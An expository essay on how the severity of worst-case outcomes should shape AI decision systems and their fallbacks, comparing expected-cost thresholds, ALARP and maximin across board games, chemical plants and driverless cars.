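# How the severity of the worst outcome should shape AI decision systems and their fallback behaviour

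## What severity, risk and fallback mean

An AI decision system is a program that selects actions, or recommends them to a person, by rules that it has at least partly learned from data. Such programs play games, help to run factories and drive cars, and all of them sometimes select the wrong action. The harm a wrong action can do varies greatly between these uses. Engineers who build aircraft, power stations and chemical plants have long distinguished severity from risk. Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, whatever its likelihood. Risk combines severity with probability. A fallback is what a system does when it fails, is unsure or leaves the conditions its developers built it for. Engineers, regulators and machine-learning researchers disagree about how far severity should shape the rest of the design, especially the fallback.

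### One error rate in three settings

Suppose a program chooses wrongly once in every 1,000 decisions. If it plays a board game with about 40 moves a game, it errs about once every 25 games. If it runs a chemical reactor and adjusts the controls once a minute, it errs once or twice a day. If it drives a car and decides ten times a second, it errs every 100 seconds. (These decision rates are illustrative, and real systems vary widely.) Most of these errors are harmless, but how much harm the others do depends on the setting.

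In the board game the worst outcome is a lost game. Only the player bears it, nothing needs repair, and the program can start again at once. The same is true of video games. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight of learning programs, notes that nobody who runs an agent on Atari games cares if it dies millions of times while it learns. The researchers therefore had to define their own catastrophes, such as the Pong paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent that loses a game returns to the starting state, whereas some real-world actions are irreversibly bad. The learning algorithms of that time could identify bad states only by visiting them, which is tolerable where a visit does no harm.

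The common bad outcome at the reactor is a spoiled batch or a lost day's production. The owner bears the loss, and the plant makes another batch tomorrow. In the worst outcome, pressure climbs until the vessel bursts, kills workers and spreads toxic gas over neighbours who had no say in the plant. Nobody can undo that harm, and there may be no reactor left to make another batch. Few AI programs hold such authority at present. *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (Koelemij, 2026) lists their current uses in industry as mostly prediction, planning, optimisation and advice to operators.

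Whether a failure is recoverable depends on whose loss is considered. After a fatal crash, the company that runs a self-driving car can correct the software and resume driving the next day. The loss is permanent for the person killed, who may be a passenger or a cyclist who never agreed to ride in the car.

### Harm, hazard and severity

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A day's lost production fits that definition badly. Other definitions are wider. The safety-engineering text *Definitions* adds any other loss that regulators or stakeholders count as harmful, and the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used hazard analysis method, lists loss of power generation and loss of customer satisfaction alongside loss of life. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering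 Safety in Machine Learning*, counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. A lost game falls below any sensible threshold, but a spoiled batch may fall on either side, depending on who sets the threshold.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a vessel above its safe pressure or a car blocking an ambulance. Such a state doesn't always cause harm, since the pressure may drop again or the ambulance may find another route. A hazard is also distinct from its causes, such as a stuck valve or a misread sensor. The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to keep causes out of the list of hazards, because one dangerous state can arise in many ways, including some in which every component works as specified. A hazard must also be a state that engineers could want to prevent. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft must be in flight to crash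 from the sky, because aircraft are built to fly.

Severity scales depend heavily on whether the damage is permanent. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review of work on programs that learn by trial and error, grades a danger by its worst possible result: low for a minor inconvenience, medium for a temporary change to whatever suffers it, high for a permanent change, and fatal for the end of its functioning. The OPSS risk lexicon, from the UK's product-safety regulator, describes a European scheme whose four categories likewise depend on how far an injured person can recover. Designers need to state whose loss such a scale measures, or a wrecked machine and a dead pedestrian can fall into the same class. The review's top class covers both the death of a human and the destruction of the program's own vehicle, yet the review also allows that a crash of costly robotic equipment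 may count as medium.

### Exposure, probability and risk

An error causes harm only if circumstances let it. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting that harm. In conditional probabilities,

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(event, given exposure) × P(no escape, given the event).

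Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which reproduces terms used by road-vehicle engineers, defines exposure as being in a situation that becomes hazardous if the failure happens at that moment. In the car example, suppose that one decision in 100,000 comes when someone is about to step into the car's path, that the program gets one in 1,000 of those decisions wrong, and that the person fails to jump clear half the time. The probability of a collision is then 0.00001 × 0.001 × 0.5, or five in a billion per decision. At ten decisions a second, that makes about one collision in every 5,600 hours of driving. The rate of harm is therefore far lower than the program's error rate, although this estimate is rough because a program that misses a pedestrian in one tenth of a second will often miss the same pedestrian in the next.

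ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability, meaning the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Because a driverless car has no driver to react, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose assessing the car's own fallback instead. They would rate the probability that the car reaches a safe condition before the hazard causes harm.

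Risk brings the parts together. ISO/IEC ask only for a "combination" of probability and severity and leave its form open. The simplest form is a sum over all outcomes, each with probability pᵢ and loss Lᵢ:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

Suppose that at the reactor, one error in 1,000 spoils a day's production and one in 10,000 wrecks equipment and closes the plant for 30 days. If one decision in 1,000 is an error, the probability per decision is one in a million for a spoiled day and one in ten million for a closure. At one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, the expected annual loss is about 0.5 days from spoiled production and 1.6 days from closures. Closures are ten times rarer but contribute three quarters of the risk. This calculation requires the probabilities, and Varshney uses "risk" only when they are known and "uncertainty" when they are not.

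### The worst outcome, conceivable and assumed

A worst-case outcome that can guide a design is the most severe outcome that a stated set of failures and conditions can produce. Without a stated set, someone can always imagine a worse outcome by adding another failure or condition, such as a stuck relief valve, a dead alarm, wind blowing towards a school or a lorry blocking the road out.

The severity of the worst outcome depends on which other safeguards are working. If a chemical reactor's relief valve and independent shutdown system both work, the worst that the program controlling it can do may be to spoil a batch. If both have failed, the same wrong decision can burst the vessel, even though the program and its error rate have not changed.

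The *STPA Handbook* separates what designers control from what they do not. In its example, a plant releases toxic material while the wind happens to carry the cloud away from people. The release still counts as a hazard because it would lead to deaths in a worst-case environment, and the analyst assigns no probability to the wind. This is a sound way to find dangerous states, but analysts must still judge which failures to assume. Every system looks harmless if they assume too few, while assuming too many makes nearly every system look catastrophic, so severity no longer helps anyone choose between designs.

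### Kinds of fallback

In Shinde and colleagues' account of vehicles, a fallback takes over when the main driving function fails or the car leaves the conditions for which its makers validated it. Most fallbacks that designers use belong to one of five kinds.

The program can abstain, which is known in machine learning as the reject option. The model reports that it cannot give a reliable answer, and a person usually examines the case. The difficulty is deciding when the model should abstain. Classifiers commonly treat a case as doubtful when it falls near the boundary between two categories. Varshney points out that distance from the boundary means very little where the training data had few or no examples, so a prediction can be unreliable even when the case is far from the boundary. He would always send rare combinations of features to a person.

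An AI system can ask a person for help while it keeps working, or it can give up control. Both take time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems in robots, requires a limit on the handover delay and a safe way for the robot to wait if the delay exceeds its remaining margin.

The standard way for an AI system to hand over to a simpler controller is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from the high-performance component to a simpler, verified one whenever the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. *GURU* (2026) applies this architecture to engineering and operations. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) makes a similar case for prediction services. If some of the input data fail, a smaller model that never used those inputs performs as well as before, but no one can predict how badly the main model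 will perform.

An AI system can fall back to reduced function, such as running at lower speed or doing only low-risk tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires this mode to have its own explicit boundary, so that operators do not treat it as normal operation with slightly worse results.

Finally, the system can stop, which ends its task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates fallbacks that end the task from those that preserve it. Stopping protects people only if it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some systems have no safe state when stopped. IEC (2003), in the first edition of its standard for process plants, notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only while something keeps controlling the process. A driverless vehicle seeks a stopped or otherwise stable state that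 engineers call a minimal risk condition.

The three settings offer very different choices.

| Fallback | Board game | Chemical reactor | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Rarely; the rules usually demand a move | Yes, if ordinary controls can hold the last settings | No; a car without new commands keeps moving |
| Ask a person | Yes, if rules and clock allow | Yes, if the operator has minutes | For a blocked road, but not in the second before a collision |
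| Simpler controller | Yes, a weaker program | Yes, conventional control loops | Only if the maker fitted a separate one |
| Reduced function | Yes, with weaker play | Often, at a lower feed rate | Yes, at lower speed or towards the shoulder |
| Stop | Yes, resign | Usually, though some processes still need cooling | Yes, but its safety depends on the place |

These entries describe designs, which may not work as intended in practice. Shinde and colleagues compare the fallback an architecture is designed to provide with the one that evidence supports in a given scene. They list blocked road shoulders and sun glare among the causes of a difference between the two. They also classify fallbacks by the state the system ends up in. A fail-safe system goes directly to a safe state, typically a standstill. A fail-degraded system continues within tighter limits, and a fail-operational system continues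 at full function using redundant parts.

Designers often arrange several fallbacks in order, based on a judgement about severity. The robot controller in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) brakes first. If that fails, it backs up to an earlier position, then plans again, and calls a person only as a last step. Braking comes first because its designers assume that it is safe from every state in which the robot operates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives cases in which that assumption would be false: a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something dangerous. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* also asks developers to report how often each fallback is used, since a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is useless.

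### What severity is not

The difficulty of a task does not determine how dangerous it is. Programmers took decades to write a program that could play Go at a professional level, yet a bad move injures nobody. Keeping a vessel below its bursting pressure is simple enough for a spring-loaded valve, but people may die if the valve sticks. A program's skill at hard tasks is therefore poor evidence that it should be used for dangerous ones.

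Severity is also separate from how often a system errs, and a system that errs less often can have worse accidents. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion more violent. A thinner tank with a relief valve can be safer. The chapter applies the point to machine learning, where developers tend to work on accuracy and overlook mechanisms that would make a mistake harmless. The usual training objective encourages this because, as Varshney notes, it measures the gap between predicted and true values, which can be the same size for a trivial error and a lethal one.

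### Four views of what severity should change

Engineers and theorists draw four different conclusions from these definitions. Some would multiply each outcome's loss by its probability and choose the design with the lowest total. Others would design for the worst outcome under stated assumptions, because they doubt that anyone knows the probabilities of rare failures well enough to use them. Varshney lends support to this view by counting the reduction of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from missing knowledge) as part of safety. Many standards bodies sort hazards into severity classes and require more dependable protection against the more severe ones, as process plants do with four safety integrity levels. A fourth group would compare the system with what it replaces, such as a human driver, and accept it if it does less harm.

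The views differ on three questions. The first is whether shutting down or stopping is safe. If it always were, designing for the worst outcome would sacrifice little more than some output. Where it isn't, someone has to weigh one danger against another. The second is whether anyone can know the chance of a rare fatal failure. Without that probability, designers can't calculate the most important term in the weighted sum, and a comparison with human drivers rests on too few deaths to be reliable. The third is whether designers can judge severity before a system goes into use. If they put a hazard in the wrong class, it gets the wrong protection, however well built that protection is.

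## The case for weighing every outcome by its expected cost

People who weigh outcomes by expected cost multiply the severity of each outcome by its probability. The system then takes the action with the lowest expected loss, and falling back is one of the available actions, with an expected loss of its own. A program that runs a reactor and a program that plays Go can therefore use the same decision rule, with the difference in danger reflected only in the probabilities and losses they use.

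The main argument for this view is that any other policy buys less safety for the same money. Suppose a company spends $50 million for every death it prevents at its refinery but won't spend $1 million per death prevented on its lorries. If it moved $50 million from the refinery to the lorries, one more person would die at the refinery and 50 fewer would die on the roads. Every design leaves out some protection that money could have bought, so even designers who refuse to put a figure on harm imply one by where they stop spending.

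### When to act and when to fall back

Let p be the probability that the system's chosen action is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of the fallback. Suppose that a correct action costs nothing and that the fallback costs the same whether or not the action would have been correct. The expected loss from acting is then

p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = p × L.

The fallback costs c for certain. The system should therefore act while

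p × L < c, which is the same as p < c / L.

The threshold is c / L. If the loss is ten times larger, the threshold is ten times lower and the system falls back more readily. If the fallback is as bad as the error it would prevent, the threshold is 1 and the system should never use it. When an error can have several outcomes, L is their average loss, weighted by the probability of each outcome given that the error has occurred.

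Chow derived a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems with a reject option in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If every wrong answer costs one unit and declining to answer costs c, the system should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the system answers whenever the probability exceeds 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Designers therefore need to know only which side of the threshold a case falls on, although that is still hard to determine when the threshold is one in a million.

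Researchers still treat Chow's rule as the standard for optimal rejection, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the rejection cost varies from case to case. A self-driving car would need this version, because stopping is more dangerous on a motorway than in an empty car park.

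Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general formula, in which every combination of decision and true state has its own cost. Write A₀ and A₁ for the cost of acting when the action is right and when it is wrong, and F₀ and F₁ for the cost of falling back in the same two cases. The system should fall back once p exceeds

p* = (F₀ − A₀) / [(F₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − F₁)].

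If a correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs L and the fallback always costs c, this reduces to c / L.

A system that weighs outcomes by expected cost should sometimes act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. He supposes that refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, while approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. With the same fraud detector, the threshold is lower for the larger payment because wrongly approving it would lose more money.

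Elkan recommends training the model on the data as they stand, having it estimate probabilities, and applying the costs only afterwards. The usual alternative is to change the mix of training examples. Under his theorem, for instance, developers would keep only one harmless example in 99 to move a learner's threshold from 50% to 1%. He argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Applying costs at the end also lets an operator change the cost assigned to a failure without retraining the model. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, supports this approach with a tool that finds the threshold with the lowest stated cost, and its documentation cites Elkan.

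All costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known set of German loan applications, which are 0 for a correct decision, 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for lending to someone who defaults. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should cost the same. He compares a bank with four customers, one for each combination of loan decision and customer type, with a bank whose four customers all borrow and repay. The second bank is 8 units better off, but the published costs put the difference at 6. A plant's designers would make a similar mistake if they counted lost output as a cost of the fallback and counted the same output as a gain whenever the program acted correctly.

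The rule also depends on p being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, tends to produce estimates too close to 0 or 1. Such a model could put the chance of error at one in 10,000 when it is actually one in 100, and a plant with a threshold of one in 1,000 would carry on when it should have fallen back.

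### The threshold in a game, a plant and a car

The same formula gives very different thresholds in the three settings.

| Setting | Loss from an error (L) | Cost of the fallback (c) | Act while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | One game | One game, lost by resigning | 1 |
| Chemical plant | $200,000 for a spoiled batch | $2,000 for a spell on conventional controls | 1% |
| Driverless car | $14.2 million for one death | $10 for a stop | About 1 in 1.4 million |

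The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The other sums are illustrative, and the car's threshold assumes that the stop itself harms nobody.

At the plant, 1% is the right threshold only if the worst result of an error is a spoiled batch. If one such error in 100 also kills a worker, the average loss rises from $200,000 to $342,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. If one error in ten kills a worker, the threshold is about 0.12%. Weighing outcomes by expected cost can therefore give a rare death more weight than the common loss without a separate rule for deaths.

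For the car, p has to describe the scene in front of it. The earlier example put the chance of hitting someone at five in a billion for an average decision. Even if every collision were fatal, that is about 1/140 of the threshold, so the car drives on. When someone is about to step into the road, the chance in the same example is one in 2,000, about 700 times the threshold, and the car should stop. This works only if the program detects the person, because otherwise its estimate of p stays low when the true chance is high.

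### Why games suit this view

Resigning a game guarantees a loss, so if only the result matters, expected cost favours playing on while any chance of winning remains. Yet DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which was scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10% (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Resigning at that point makes sense on expected cost only if the time and effort saved are worth at least as much as a 10% chance of winning.

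Playing out lost games would have wasted computing time for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing against itself. It played 4.9 million games in about three days of training and searched for roughly 0.4 seconds before each move, so abandoning a lost game 100 moves early saved about 40 seconds of search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the training software set the resignation threshold automatically, keeping the share of abandoned games that the program could have won below 5%. To measure that share, the researchers had the program play 10% of the games to the end without resigning.

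AlphaGo Zero's developers could test its resignation threshold by making it play on in one game in ten and checking whether it would have won. Each test used little electricity, and they could repeat it as often as they liked. A reactor's operators cannot ignore one shutdown signal in ten to see whether the vessel bursts. The developers also played each new version against the best so far over 400 games and adopted it only if it won more than 55%. Between equal players, chance typically moves the result of 400 games by about 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate 5 points above even is fairly good evidence of a stronger player. By contrast, 400 accident-free trips would provide almost no evidence about an error that kills once in a million trips.

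Repetition matters because an expected loss is an average. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that the usual argument for minimising average loss relies on the law of large numbers, but a deployed system handles only a finite number of cases. Its actual losses may be much worse than the average, even if its rule is the best available. They conclude that minimising expected cost is enough only where outcomes are too mild to count as harm, such as losing a game.

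The loss in a game is also bounded, since AlphaGo scores no defeat lower than −1. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest margin possible. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told reporters afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). It would therefore choose a safe path to a narrow win over a slightly riskier path to a large one.

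This scoring had a drawback when AlphaGo was behind. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, in which its play collapsed once its chance of winning had dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost it points or future opportunities. The scoring did not discourage such moves, because a heavy defeat scored the same as a narrow one.

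This did no harm in Go, but it would be dangerous in a plant controller that scored only "accident" or "no accident". Once a small leak looked almost certain, the controller could gamble on a slim chance of preventing it, even if the gamble might burst the vessel. People who favour expected cost would answer that the designers had left out severity, and that a burst vessel should carry a far larger L than a leak. That answer is sound, but it requires designers to assign a number to every severe outcome, including deaths.

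### Putting a figure on a death

Hazardous plants already compare lives with production, though many people object that the two have no common scale. *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, an essay for engineers at such plants, accepts that most people regard a human life as inherently valuable and not reducible to dollars, but it points out that many companies rank hazards with a table of consequences. In a typical table, the most severe row places a fatality or several serious injuries beside a financial loss of $10 million or more.

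The essay concludes that the table values a life at $10 million. That figure is too exact, because the row has no upper limit and would also include a loss of $500 million. The essay's argument about AI is stronger. Engineers can overrule the table when a result seems wrong, but a program that balances safety against output needs explicit weights and limits, which someone has to choose before it runs.

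Governments normally set such a weight using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to preventing one expected death when they compare costs and benefits. The US Department of Transportation bases its VSL on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that anyone would agree to be killed for that sum. The VSL suits designers setting a car's stopping threshold because they don't know who will die, only that a higher threshold adds a small risk for many people.

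The figure is uncertain, but less so than many critics suppose. The department's value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen with prices and real incomes. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. If a stop costs $10, those two values give thresholds of about one in 520,000 and one in 1.3 million. The thresholds differ by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the likely error in estimating how often a rare fatal failure occurs.

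A better criticism of the VSL is that it does not show who bears the risk. It reflects what people will pay for their own safety. In the car example, the passenger or the operator saves the $10, while the person who dies may be a cyclist who saves nothing. The calculation combines the saving and the risk as if both fell on the same person.

Designers who would rather not assign a cost to the fallback can use either of two methods that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They can limit the average loss on the cases the system decides for itself and have it decide as many cases as that limit allows, or they can fix the share of cases it must decide and minimise the average loss on those. Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system acts when a case's expected loss is below some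 threshold and falls back when it is above. Under Chow's rule that threshold equals the cost of the fallback, so a designer who sets a limit or a quota has implied a cost without stating it. This supports the claim that no designer can avoid weighing the fallback against the risk of error. Both methods also need a figure for each kind of error, so designers must still compare a death with a spoiled batch.

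### Weighing with a bias towards safety

British law also weighs risks against the burden of reducing them, but it favours precaution. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

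Under plain weighing, a company can reject a precaution if its cost C exceeds its benefit B. Under ALARP it can do so only if

C > k × B,

where k is a "proportion factor" greater than 1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, believes that k should rise with the level of risk, but it has published no formula for it. In its guidance to inspectors, HSE adds that this bias partly makes up for imprecise estimates, because mistakes in the comparison cost more lives where the risk is high.

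Under the guidance, the sacrifice, C, also includes lost production during a temporary shutdown, although HSE expects companies to save money by making changes during planned maintenance. A company's inability to pay doesn't count. If several precautions pass the test, the company must adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. In practice, inspectors mostly compare a plant with established good practice. They rarely do the explicit calculation, turning to it where no such practice exists.

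Courts and inspectors apply this test to precautions, not to a program's individual decisions, but the same factor would fit the threshold for falling back. The system would act only when p is below c / (k × L). With an illustrative k of 10, the plant's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1% and the car's from one in 1.4 million to one in 14 million.

HSE also sets limits that no calculation of benefits can normally override. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional groups. The limit for members of the public is one in 10,000 when somebody else imposes the risk on them. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable and usually requires nothing further. ALARP applies between these levels. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", since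 most industries do much better. In British construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies misuse such targets.

The limits cap the total risk to any one person, which a rule that looks at one decision at a time does not do. Suppose a passenger commutes in the driverless car, and once on each trip, driving on carries a risk of death just below the car's threshold of one in 1.4 million. Each decision to drive on is correct by expected cost. But after 142 trips, or 71 days at two trips a day, the passenger has run a one-in-10,000 chance of death, which is HSE's limit for a whole year.

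The difference is even larger for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. Fifty deaths at that rate amount to one expected death every 100 years. At the US value, that is $142,000 a year, less than the price of one spoiled batch in the plant example. Plain weighing would justify spending no more than that to remove the danger. Even with k at 10, the limit would be $1.42 million a year, which a profitable site could pay and stay open.

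HSE explains its stricter view partly by saying that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A supporter of expected cost can include this aversion by counting ten simultaneous deaths as more than ten times the loss of one. The method of calculation stays the same, but the extra weight comes from a judgement about what society will tolerate rather than from what individuals pay to protect themselves.

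### Who rejects the weighing

HSE rejects weighing for risks above its limits, even weighing biased towards safety. It bases the limits on what it calls an equity-based criterion, the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. An activity whose risk can't be reduced below the limit should not normally continue, whatever its benefits. HSE also argues that some consequences are too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. A larger k doesn't answer this objection, because the objection concerns who suffers and how badly.

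Others go further and hold that certain hazards are morally unacceptable at any level of risk. HSE reports this position without adopting it. People who hold it believe that no benefit could justify exposure to the hazard, so giving the harm more weight in the calculation would not answer their objection.

Defenders of weighing can cite HSE's own warning that decisions based only on equity may rest on unrealistic worst cases, and so alarm the public needlessly or buy safety at disproportionate cost. An absolute ban also doesn't help when every option carries some risk of death, as when a plant must choose between two dangerous ways of making the same product. Somebody then has to compare the risks, and expected cost is the most explicit way to do it.

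That reply assumes that the probabilities are roughly right. Varshney and Alemzadeh, both engineers, object only to this assumption. They doubt that anyone can know the probability distribution needed to calculate the average loss when a system makes few decisions or meets conditions that its training data did not cover. A designer who shares that doubt may accept the value assigned to every loss and still refuse to use p × L to decide when a dangerous system keeps running.

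## The case for designing to the worst outcome

Designers who do not trust the probability in p × L can leave it out and compare only the worst that each option could lead to. The pure form of this view is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on the idea in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). If L(a, s) is the loss from option a when the world is in state s, the rule selects the option with the smallest value of

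max L(a, s), taken over every possible s.

The worst-case rule ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion disaster counts as much as a likely one. Milder rules exist, but arguments about them start from this one.

### Minimax in games

Programs that play board games often use a rule with nearly the same formula, called minimax. Suppose a chess program can choose between a move that draws whatever the opponent does and a move that wins unless the opponent finds one difficult reply, in which case it loses. Minimax selects the draw, which is sensible against a strong opponent, who will probably find the reply. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, minimising expected cost also selects the draw whenever the opponent finds the reply more than half the time.

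Minimax in a game is a forecast of what an opponent will do, and it would be just as sound if neither player minded losing. No opponent decides when a relief valve sticks. A designer who plans for a stuck valve may think it very unlikely, but plans for it because of what would follow. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for one special kind of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he described the rule as choosing as if your enemy were going to assign your place in society. A chemical plant has such an enemy only if somebody is trying to sabotage it. Otherwise, its designers need another reason to plan for the worst outcome.

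### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the local job is a dull life, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the local job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge, and driverless cars could never be used.

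Harsanyi, an economist, traces the fault to a lack of continuity. A sensible rule gives the crash less weight as its chance shrinks towards zero, but maximin gives it full weight until the chance is exactly zero.

Rawls knew that the rule often goes wrong. In an example of his own, one lottery pays either nothing or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. With n at 1,000, maximin takes the second lottery for the sake of a guaranteed thousandth and gives up the chance of 1,000. The Stanford entry replies that this would be the right choice for someone who needed that thousandth to stay alive. Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold:

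- the chooser has no secure basis for estimating probabilities;
- the option that maximin selects is acceptable, and the chooser cares little about gaining more than it guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls had in mind people who choose the basic principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, and who cannot reverse the choice once they make it. Designers of AI systems face more ordinary decisions, and the conditions fit some of them much better than others.

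| Condition | Board game | Chemical plant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | No; the program can play millions of test games | Yes for a burst vessel, no for a spoiled batch | Yes for rare scenes, no for common ones |
| Safe option acceptable | No; resigning loses the game | Usually; a shutdown costs output | Depends on where the car stops |
| Other options intolerable | No; a lost game injures nobody | Yes; a burst vessel can kill | Yes; a collision can kill |

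A plant with a safe shutdown meets all three conditions for its worst hazards, while a board game meets none. A car is harder to classify because stopping can be dangerous. When it is, every option has a death as its worst outcome, so maximin cannot rank them. Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role and that the other two conditions are crucial. If he was right, the case for maximin at a plant or in a car depends more on whether a safe state exists than on how good the probability estimates are.

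Harsanyi replies that maximin gives reasonable results only where maximising expected utility would give equally good results, or nearly so. In the plant example, suppose a burst vessel would cost $1 billion in deaths and damage, and a shutdown costs $200,000. Minimising expected cost then means shutting down once the chance of a burst exceeds one in 5,000. If the estimated chance is one in 1,000, both rules lead to a shutdown. If it is one in 100,000, maximin still leads to a shutdown, while minimising expected cost means keeping the plant running.

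An operator who follows maximin when the estimated chance of a burst vessel is one in 100,000 might suspect that the estimate is wrong by a factor of 20 or more. The operator might instead accept the estimate but give a burst more weight than its expected loss. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls the first reason ambiguity-aversion and the second risk-avoidance. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's theory and the precautionary principle, which favours protection against serious harm before the evidence is complete. It also shows how either reason can support a rule that gives the worst case extra weight but still considers other outcomes.

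### How engineers allow for unknown probabilities

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) argues that engineers should be cautious because their risk estimates may be wrong. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded, so its builders thought it unsinkable and fitted lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson, a philosopher of technology, imagines a new ship whose risk analysis is so favourable that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because an error in the calculations would be disastrous.

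A supporter of expected cost can try to include that possibility in the calculation. Suppose the analysis gives the ship a one-in-ten-million chance of sinking during its life, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 100,000, which is 100 times higher, so the cost per life saved drops to about $10 million. The lifeboats now pass the test, because the US Department of Transportation assigns $14.2 million to a death. If the chance of a mistaken analysis is 0.1% instead, the cost is about $90 million and they fail. Nobody can measure the chance that the analysis is mistaken, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

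Safety factors deal with the same problem more crudely. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. The extra strength covers heavier loads and weaker materials than expected. It also covers faulty theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, for which no one can look up a probability. Even the chance that a material is unusually weak is hard to estimate, because test data often cannot show which of two standard probability curves describes the material. The curves are close for typical samples but can differ greatly for the very weak ones, which are the ones that break.

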